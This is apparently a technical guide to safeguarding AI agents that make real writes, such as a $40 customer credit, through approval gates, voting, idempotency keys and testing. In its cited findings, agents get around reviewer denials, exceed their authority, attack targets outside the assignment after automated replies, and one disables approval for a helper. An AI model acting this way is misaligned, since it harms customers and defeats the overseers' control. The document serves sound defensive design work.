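If the record shows only that the reviewer approved `add_credit`, the agent could use that approval to credit $400 instead of the approved amount, or to credit another customer. Tying the approval to a fingerprint of the call's arguments prevents this, because changing any argument changes the fingerprint. The fingerprint must also cover free text, or the agent could reword an approved email to include an internal remark.

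An approval should also expire. A harness that acts on a three-day-old approval may pay a customer whom a colleague has already paid by hand. The check in step 4 catches changes in the records it reads. A time limit also reduces the risk from changes elsewhere, such as a customer agreeing by phone to take a replacement instead.

Finally, one execution has to use the approval up. Otherwise five runs that propose an identical credit could all use the same approval. The harness can enforce all of this with a short check:

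```
before sending write:
    in one atomic step:
        if approval is refused, expired or used: block
        if fingerprint(write) ≠ approval.fingerprint: block
        mark approval as used
    send write with the task's idempotency key
```

If the connection drops, a retry with the same key is part of the same execution and needs no new approval. The account could still change between the final check and the write. If the service supports conditional writes, the harness can send the account's version number with the credit, so that the service rejects the credit if the account has changed.

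Users often prefer broader permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users of its coding agent had bypassed permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

Agents can also act on permissions from earlier tasks that no longer apply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of dots, the company's always-on agents, on chains of related tasks. The agents' authority often changed between tasks without an announcement. Dots moderately exceeded their authority in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten, though never with severe results. In a separate test, they adapted correctly in all 17 cases where the permission change was explicit. Telling agents clearly when a permission expires may therefore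 help, but the harness should still enforce the expiry.

### How extra runs load the reviewer

Suppose the company handles 200 tasks a day, with five runs per task and two writes per run. The number of approval requests depends on where the operator puts the gate. The last column assumes a reviewer spends 15 seconds on each request.

| Position of the gate | Requests a day | Review time |
|---|---|---|
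| Inside every run | 2,000 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| After selection, one request per write | 400 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| After selection, one request per task | 200 | 50 minutes |

A request that combines two writes takes longer to read, so the last row probably understates the time. But the reviewer can compare the credit with the email that announces it and would notice if the email promised $400.

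With an approval gate inside every run, 1,600 of the 2,000 approval requests are for writes from runs that lose the vote. If the harness executes each write as soon as the reviewer approves it, the reviewer can also let through the duplicates that the gate should prevent. For example, if five runs request the same correct credit at different times, each request looks right and the reviewer approves all five.

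### One refusal for the whole task

Repeated requests also give a bad write more chances. If a reviewer independently misses a bad request 5% of the time, and five runs each request the same bad action, the chance that the reviewer accepts at least one is:

1 − 0.95^5 = 22.6%

Four refusals don't help if the reviewer approves the fifth request. If one refusal applies to every run of the task, the chance that the write is approved stays at 5%.

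The reviewer's decisions may not be independent. Someone who has just refused a credit may recognize it when it is requested again, which lowers the risk. If the reviewer misses bad requests only because the screen is confusing, all five requests pass or fail together, and the risk is again 5%. The decisions are closer to independent when five reviewers each receive one request, because none of them knows that a colleague has already refused the credit.

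Runs may word the same request differently, so after a refusal the harness should pause every run of the task and ask the reviewer what the refusal covers. A reviewer who answers "wrong customer" might still approve a credit to the right one, but "no credit is due" rules out a credit to anyone. If several runs proposed different customers, the harness should show those options together, because showing them one at a time after each refusal would again give a bad write several chances to be approved.

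Agents sometimes try to get around a refusal. OpenAI tested how models react when an automated reviewer denies an action and tells them not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of trials, mostly by repeating a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning from the work environment, such as an access error, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of trials and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, but a refusal that covers only one tool or one run leaves room for such workarounds.

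### How people approve in practice

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. A plan is easier to judge than a single command, though people may also reject plans because they prefer a different approach. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, so software shouldn't treat ten approvals as evidence that the user trusts the next action.

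Anthropic also tested reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior was being measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At the pace assumed above, a reviewer with 2,000 requests a day would pass 50 within the first 15 minutes.

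The result may exaggerate how careless people are at work. The testers used a special environment, knew they were being evaluated and had no projects of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the study while announcing that automatic approval would become the default. Even so, the 86% miss rate is far above the 5% in the earlier calculation. Operators shouldn't assume their own reviewers have a low miss rate without measuring it.

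### Automatic approval

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that judges whether to allow an action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reads and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, which reviews riskier calls such as shell commands and requests to outside services. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This prevents the agent from arguing to the classifier for a bad action, and hostile text in a file from influencing the classifier directly.

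In the tester study, the classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%), and its block rate did not depend on how long the session had lasted. The testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked. Requiring their approval as well as the classifier's would have stopped only six more, so a reviewer who clicks through prompts adds almost nothing to the classifier.

Other tests gave different miss rates.

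| Test of the classifier | Dangerous actions it missed |
|---|---|
| 1,053 commands from the tester study | 11% |
| 52 real actions in which an agent exceeded its instructions | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks from Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |

The classifier also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in a sample of 10,000. The 17% figure is probably the most relevant to unintended writes, although it comes from only 52 cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as permission. A single-use approval avoids this mistake because permission doesn't have to be inferred from earlier messages.

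The support agent gets the customer number from a search. Because the classifier doesn't receive the tools' results, it can't check whether that number belongs to the right person. Anthropic doesn't consider auto mode a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Among sessions from real use that its safety system had already flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

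### How reliably agents ask first

Some agents decide when to ask for approval. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* listed confirmation prompts before critical actions as a safeguard for an early browser agent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) scores three models on whether they request confirmation when they should. The three models scored 0.98 to 1.00 for financial transactions, 0.98 to 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 to 0.94 for other confirmations. The older GPT-5.2 scored 1.00, 1.00 and 0.94, so newer models haven't improved on this test.

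Small differences in score matter more when an agent runs repeatedly. If a score of 0.98 means that an agent asks for approval 98% of the time, the chance that it fails to ask in at least one of five independent runs is 9.6%. With a score of 0.93, that chance rises to 30%.

In the Astra system card, OpenAI also measured how a model behaves when given a confirmation policy, meaning written instructions on when to stop and ask. The tests used simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking records, so the rates are higher than in ordinary use.

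| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The confirmation policy in the prompt helped the weaker model most. Astra still made unauthorized transactions at a rate of 4.3%. Over five independent runs, the chance of at least one unauthorized transaction would be 19.7%, so a confirmation policy in the prompt can't replace an approval gate in the harness.

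An agent may also ask for approval and go ahead without an answer from a person. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra very hard cybersecurity tasks in a simulation, where it sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. It often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognized the messages as automated. The approval gate should accept decisions only from a logged-in reviewer, never from text in the agent's conversation.

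The agent also should not be able to change the approval gate's settings. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing tests. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for its individual actions.

### Workflows that repeat a step after a pause

Adding an approval step can itself cause duplicate writes. LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, divides an agent's work into steps called nodes. A node can call `interrupt()` to wait for a person. LangGraph saves the workflow's state until the person answers, however long that takes, then restarts the node from the beginning. Everything before the `interrupt()` call runs again, including any writes. A November 2026 copy of LangChain's documentation still describes this behavior.

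Suppose one node adds the $40 credit and then asks a person to approve the email. It adds one credit before the pause and another after it, so the customer receives $80 even though the reviewer answered only once. If five runs do this on the live system and the reviewer approves all five emails, the customer receives ten credits, or $400. A node that pauses three times would add four credits in a single run.

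LangChain recommends putting writes after the approval pause or in a separate node, and making any write before the pause idempotent. An earlier node should create and save the idempotency key, because a node that generates its own would send a different one when it restarts. Writes after the pause also need a key, because LangGraph may retry a node that fails after its write has taken effect.

The restart can also attach an answer to the wrong question. When a node contains several approval questions, LangGraph matches the saved answers to them by order. Suppose the first question is about an address change and appears only if the address is out of date, and the second is about a credit. The reviewer approves the address change, but a colleague has meanwhile updated the address by hand. On the restart, the node skips the first question, and LangGraph applies the reviewer's "yes" to the credit.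 Giving each approval its own node avoids this, and a fingerprint check would block the credit.

In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on LangChain's forum, Setu describes having to split nodes in two as a chore. Setu looked for a shortcut and found an internal flag that shows when a node is resuming, but the flag also turns on when LangGraph retries a failed node, so it doesn't reliably distinguish a resume from a retry.

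LangChain separately advises companies that record approvals in another system to have the workflow look up the decision there after it resumes, because resuming shows only that the operator has returned. If the request changes, it needs a new approval job.

### Which writes to send to a person

Reviewers pay less attention as requests pile up, so there is a good case for sending them only the writes that need human approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. It sorts actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they could do.

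Both criteria are necessary. The support agent ends every task with an email, which is irreversible, so a rule based on reversibility alone would still produce 200 approval requests a day. The operator could let confirmation emails go out automatically if they follow a fixed template and go to the customer who opened the ticket. Large payments, deletions and messages to new recipients would always need a person's approval.

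Disagreement between runs can also help decide which tasks a person should review. In a hypothetical system that handles 200 tasks a day, if the runs disagree on 15% of them, the reviewer receives 30 disputed tasks instead of all 200 and can spend more time on each.

A gate that sends only disputed writes to a human would let through any error that all the runs share. Under Li and Hai's model, five votes from one AI model, each 90% accurate, would all be wrong about 3.3% of the time, or on six or seven of the 200 daily tasks.

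A person who reviews unanimous cases may still miss a shared error if the screen shows that five of five runs agree. The reviewer could take the agreement as five separate checks when all five runs relied on the same mistaken search result. The harness can avoid this by hiding the vote count until the reviewer has decided. Similarly, the prompts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describe the action without recommending approval. When the runs disagree, the reviewer should see each proposed customer and amount, but doesn't need to know how many runs chose each.

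A reasonable compromise is to have a person review every write that could cause serious damage or can't be undone, even when the vote is unanimous. For other writes, the operator can send the reviewer all disputed tasks and a random sample of unanimous ones. With 30 disputes and 5% of the other 170 tasks, the reviewer gets about 39 requests a day. If those 170 include six or seven shared errors, the sample would contain one about every three days. It would miss most of these errors, but a careful reviewer could discover a recurring one, such as a search that always returns the older of two accounts with the same name. The operator can then correct the search or add an automatic rule for that case.

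## The controls combined in one deployment, and how to test them

No single control covers every way the $40 credit can go wrong. Five read-only runs can all choose the same wrong customer, and an idempotency key prevents duplicate credits but doesn't stop a credit to the wrong person. The pseudocode below combines the controls so that the runs can only propose writes, and one separate process, the writer, has the credential to make them.

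```
decide(ticket):
    if a choice is already saved: return it       # after a crash, don't vote again
    proposals = results of 5 parallel runs with read-only access
    choice = the proposal that at least 4 runs share, or none
    if none: give the proposals to a person and stop
    if the policy refuses choice: give the ticket to a person and stop
    if choice needs review and the reviewer refuses: record the refusal and stop
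    save choice, with one key for the credit and one for the email
    return choice

commit(choice):
    for write in (credit, email):
        in one atomic step: recheck approval and limits, reserve the amount, log "sending"
        send write with its key
        while the outcome is unknown:
            look it up, and if it isn't there, resend with the same key
            after 10 tries: log "unknown", call a person and stop
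        log the effect
```

Suppose four runs propose a credit to customer 7713, who opened the ticket, and one proposes 7731, who has the same name. The vote picks 7713. The policy software finds no earlier credit on the ticket and allows $40. Because the runs disagreed, the harness asks a reviewer, who compares both customers with the ticket and approves 7713. The writer sends the credit, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. The writer looks up the credit and finds it, so it doesn't send the credit again. It logs the credit and sends the customer one email.

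If the email service accepts no key, the writer shouldn't resend the email automatically. It should follow the operator's rule for unclear replies.

The log lets the writer continue after a crash. When Xu removed the record of planned and completed actions from a test system, all 170 trials in one comparison left an effect with no finished record. The system recovered correctly in all 300 trials with the record but in only 200 of 300 without it.

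The policy step should refuse a write whenever it can't confirm permission, including when the policy software is down. In Xu's tests, a system that refused actions without valid permission blocked all 100 unauthorized ones, and a system without this rule let all 100 through. The check didn't measurably slow the system down.

### Two wrong orders

The company may be tempted to ask for approval inside each run, before the vote. Suppose it handles 200 tasks a day, each run has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong customer, and the reviewer catches 70% of wrong proposals. Suppose also that all runs of a task share a task key, so the service pays only the first credit the reviewer approves.

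If the runs' errors are independent, the first approved credit is wrong on about 3% of tasks, or six a day. When selection comes first, a simple majority is wrong on 0.86% of tasks, so fewer than two wrong credits a day reach the reviewer, who lets one through about every two days.

If the errors are the same in every run, all five runs are wrong on 20 tasks a day. If the reviewer checks each run's request before one is selected, they approve at least one wrong request on 83% of those tasks (1 − 0.7^5). That is about 17 wrong credits a day, compared with six if the reviewer sees only the selected proposal.

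The other wrong order is to assign a key inside each run, before the vote. The harness picks run 3 and sends its credit with run 3's key. The service adds the credit, but the reply is lost and the harness crashes. After the restart, the harness repeats the vote and picks run 1, whose proposal is just as correct. The service has no record of run 1's key, so it adds another $40. The ticket's $40 limit would block the second credit only if the policy software had kept the first reservation.

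The harness can avoid this by saving the chosen write with one key for the ticket's credit, and resending it unchanged after a crash.

### Which control stops which failure

In the table, "may prevent" means that the result depends on the exact rule, the reviewer's attention or the timing.

| Control | Duplicate after a retry | Wrong customer in one run | Leftover write from a losing run | Same wrong customer in every run | Late commit |
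|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only runs | misses | misses | prevents | misses | misses |
| Vote | misses | prevents | misses | misses | misses |
| Shared policy | misses | may prevent | may prevent | may prevent | misses |
| Human approval | misses | may prevent | misses | may prevent | misses |
| Task key | prevents | misses | misses | misses | prevents |
| Status query | may prevent | misses | misses | misses | misses |
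| Log compared with billing records | detects | misses | detects | misses | detects |

The policy misses duplicates after a retry because it deliberately counts a resent credit only once. The operator can run the check in the last row every night. If the billing system has two credits and the log has one, something went wrong. The check doesn't catch a credit to the wrong customer, because both records agree.

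No control reliably stops an error that every run shares. The operator has a better chance of catching one with a rule that compares the customer number on the credit with the customer number of the person who opened the ticket, provided that the ticket system, not an agent, records the second number. If an agent fills it in, the same wrong number may appear in both places and pass the check.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) lists eight ways a workflow's effects can go wrong. The list leaves out wrong choices, such as booking the wrong city, but includes two failures that the table doesn't cover. A harness may treat an unclear reply as a success and email the customer about a credit that doesn't exist, or treat it as a failure and reverse a credit that was never added. The pseudocode avoids both by logging the outcome as unknown and stopping.

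Software can avoid such guesses only if the service offers a way to determine what happened. Trofimov and Novikov point out that the Model Context Protocol's standard labels have no field for an idempotency key, a status lookup or a way to undo a write. The operator has to find out which of these each tool supports.

### How much risk remains

Suppose the selected write is bad in 1% of tasks, the policy stops 80% of those, and the reviewer stops 70% of the rest:

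1% × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06%

That is six tasks in 10,000, or about one every eight days for a company with 200 tasks a day. The percentages are examples, and 70% may be too high for the reviewer. In Anthropic's study, the testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate 0.17% would remain. Review also helps only with writes that a person sees, so 0.20% would remain for small credits that skip it.

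Even if both percentages are accurate on average, the multiplication works only if the reviewer catches 70% of the writes that the policy missed. Suppose four-fifths of the bad writes have an obvious fault, such as a wrong amount, and the policy stops all of them. The other fifth go to the wrong customer because two customers have the same name, and the policy stops none. If the reviewer catches 77.5% of the obvious faults and 40% of the wrong-customer writes, the average over all bad writes is 70%. But only the wrong-customer writes reach the reviewer, so 0.2% × 0.6 = 0.12% remain, twice the estimate.

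The controls can also fail for the same reason. For example, the policy and the approval screen may both look up customers in the same outdated index. Let c be the chance that a shared cause defeats both controls, and let q₁ and q₂ be their separate miss rates otherwise:

chance that both miss = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂

Two controls with miss rates of 20% and 30% will both miss 6% of bad writes if they fail independently. A shared cause that makes both miss 5% of bad writes raises that to 10.7%. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on protective systems at the Large Hadron Collider, argues more generally that even a small common cause can dominate the combined failure rate when the separate failure rates are low.

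Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often automatic checks on agents' actions miss the same action. On 560 actions that the checks should have blocked, a set of fixed rules missed 13.4% and a language-model judge missed 10.5%. Only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. With two model judges that each missed 10.5%, 5.2% got past both, almost five times the 1.1% expected.

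Yang converts these results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. Two independent checks give n = 2. Pairs of model judges gave n between 1.2 and 1.6, and the fixed rules plus one judge gave n between 1.8 and 2.1. An operator who already has a model judge will probably gain more from adding fixed rules than from adding a second judge, but only if the rules suit the job. On a set of cloud and database actions they weren't written for, the rules missed 52.9%.

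Yang didn't test human reviewers or attackers who adapted to the checks. One judge often asked for human review. It missed 1.4% of the harmful actions if those requests counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't, so the lower rate depends on the person who answers the requests.

### Two reliability tests

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tests agents by repeating each task, rewording the request and making tools fail. The study ran two agent designs, each with Gemini 2.0 Flash and with GPT-4o, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Software checked the final records of the 1,280 runs, which included separate tests of single fault types. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with heavier rewording, and to 84.0% when tools also failed.

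Scores also fell when tasks were repeated. On travel tasks, the simpler agent design succeeded in 87.5% of single runs, but when each task was run twice, it succeeded both times on only 75% of tasks. Gupta writes that single-run scores overestimate reliability by 20% to 40%, but the largest drop in the published results is about 13 points. Each type of work had only five tasks, and both models date from 2024.

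Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, with five runs of each. Twelve measures cover how consistent the agents are, how they handle changes and faults, whether they can predict their own failures, and how much harm they do. For a task with success rate p, the consistency of outcomes is:

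(2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed. Four successes in five runs give a score of 0.36. An agent that credits the wrong customer every time also scores 1, so an operator should report this measure together with pass^k.

Outcome consistency remained low even for recent models, and overall reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy. Newer models broke fewer rules in the airline tasks. The most common violation across all models, as judged by a language model, was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a sandbox to real work.

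Neither test would reliably reveal a duplicate credit. When Gupta's software simulates a timeout, it returns an error without running the tool, so a retry can't duplicate the action. One of the published checks asks only whether the expected flight reservation exists and is confirmed, so a run that also booked another flight would pass.

Rabanser and colleagues also return an error in place of the call, but their software retries up to three times before passing an error to the agent. Although the software injects a fault on 20% of calls, the published pseudocode implies that only about 2% end in an error that reaches the agent. This may partly explain why most models scored close to the maximum for handling faults.

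### Testing for unintended effects

To test the support agent, the operator needs simulated billing and email services that keep their own record of every effect. After each trial, software compares that record with the one credit and one email the task allows. Comparing final records, as Li and colleagues do in their office benchmark, reveals duplicates and changes to unrelated records, but a full history also shows a double charge that the agent later refunded.

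The simulated billing service should be able to lose replies, commit late and deliver requests twice, as in Li's LIMBO benchmark. The tester should also stop the writer between sending a credit and logging it. Each test should end with exactly one credit. The software should record whether each fault happened. Xu had to leave 500 trials on each platform unresolved because nothing confirmed that the reply had been lost or delayed. Xu then ran a new set.

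The tester should execute the five runs at the same time, alongside other tickets for the same customer. If the tester executes them one by one and resets the records in between, the test can't reveal lost updates or cases where simultaneous requests exceed a limit.

For pass^k, one trial is one pass through the whole system, including all five agent runs, the vote and the commit, so testing a ticket 20 times takes 100 agent runs. A trial succeeds only if each intended effect happened exactly once and nothing else changed. The tester should separately report how often the system handed the ticket to a person, because a system that never acts would make no bad writes.

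The tester would need about 5,000 independent tasks without a bad write to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.06% of tasks end in one. A quicker test is to send known bad writes straight to the policy and the reviewer. If the controls are independent and have the miss rates assumed earlier, about 12 of 200 bad writes should get past both. A count of 25 would suggest that the controls share a weakness. The reviewer shouldn't know which requests are tests.

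### When to use a single run

Voting is worthwhile only if the errors it prevents would cost more than the extra runs. Suppose a wrong credit costs the company $40 and a single run is wrong 10% of the time. If errors are independent, voting over five runs lowers the error rate to 0.86% and saves about $3.66 per task, so it pays if each of the four extra runs costs less than 91 cents. If votes are as strongly correlated as Li and Hai measured for votes by one model, the error rate falls only to 8.7%, which saves 52 cents per task, and each extra run must cost less than 13 cents.

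Voting among different models can also improve reliability less than expected. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of programs written by 12 models, in which a majority vote of five improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if errors had been independent.

A single run is also better when the agent needs real replies partway through and the service offers no private copy, because the writes can't wait for a vote. It is also better when ordinary software can settle the doubtful point. If the ticket already contains a verified customer number, checking the credit against it takes less computation and is more dependable than asking the model five times. Even a useful vote may not justify the delay when a write is harmless and easy to reverse, such as adding a tag to a ticket.

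With a single run, only the vote becomes unnecessary. The agent should still propose its writes where possible, and the harness still needs the policy, the approval rules, the task key and the log.
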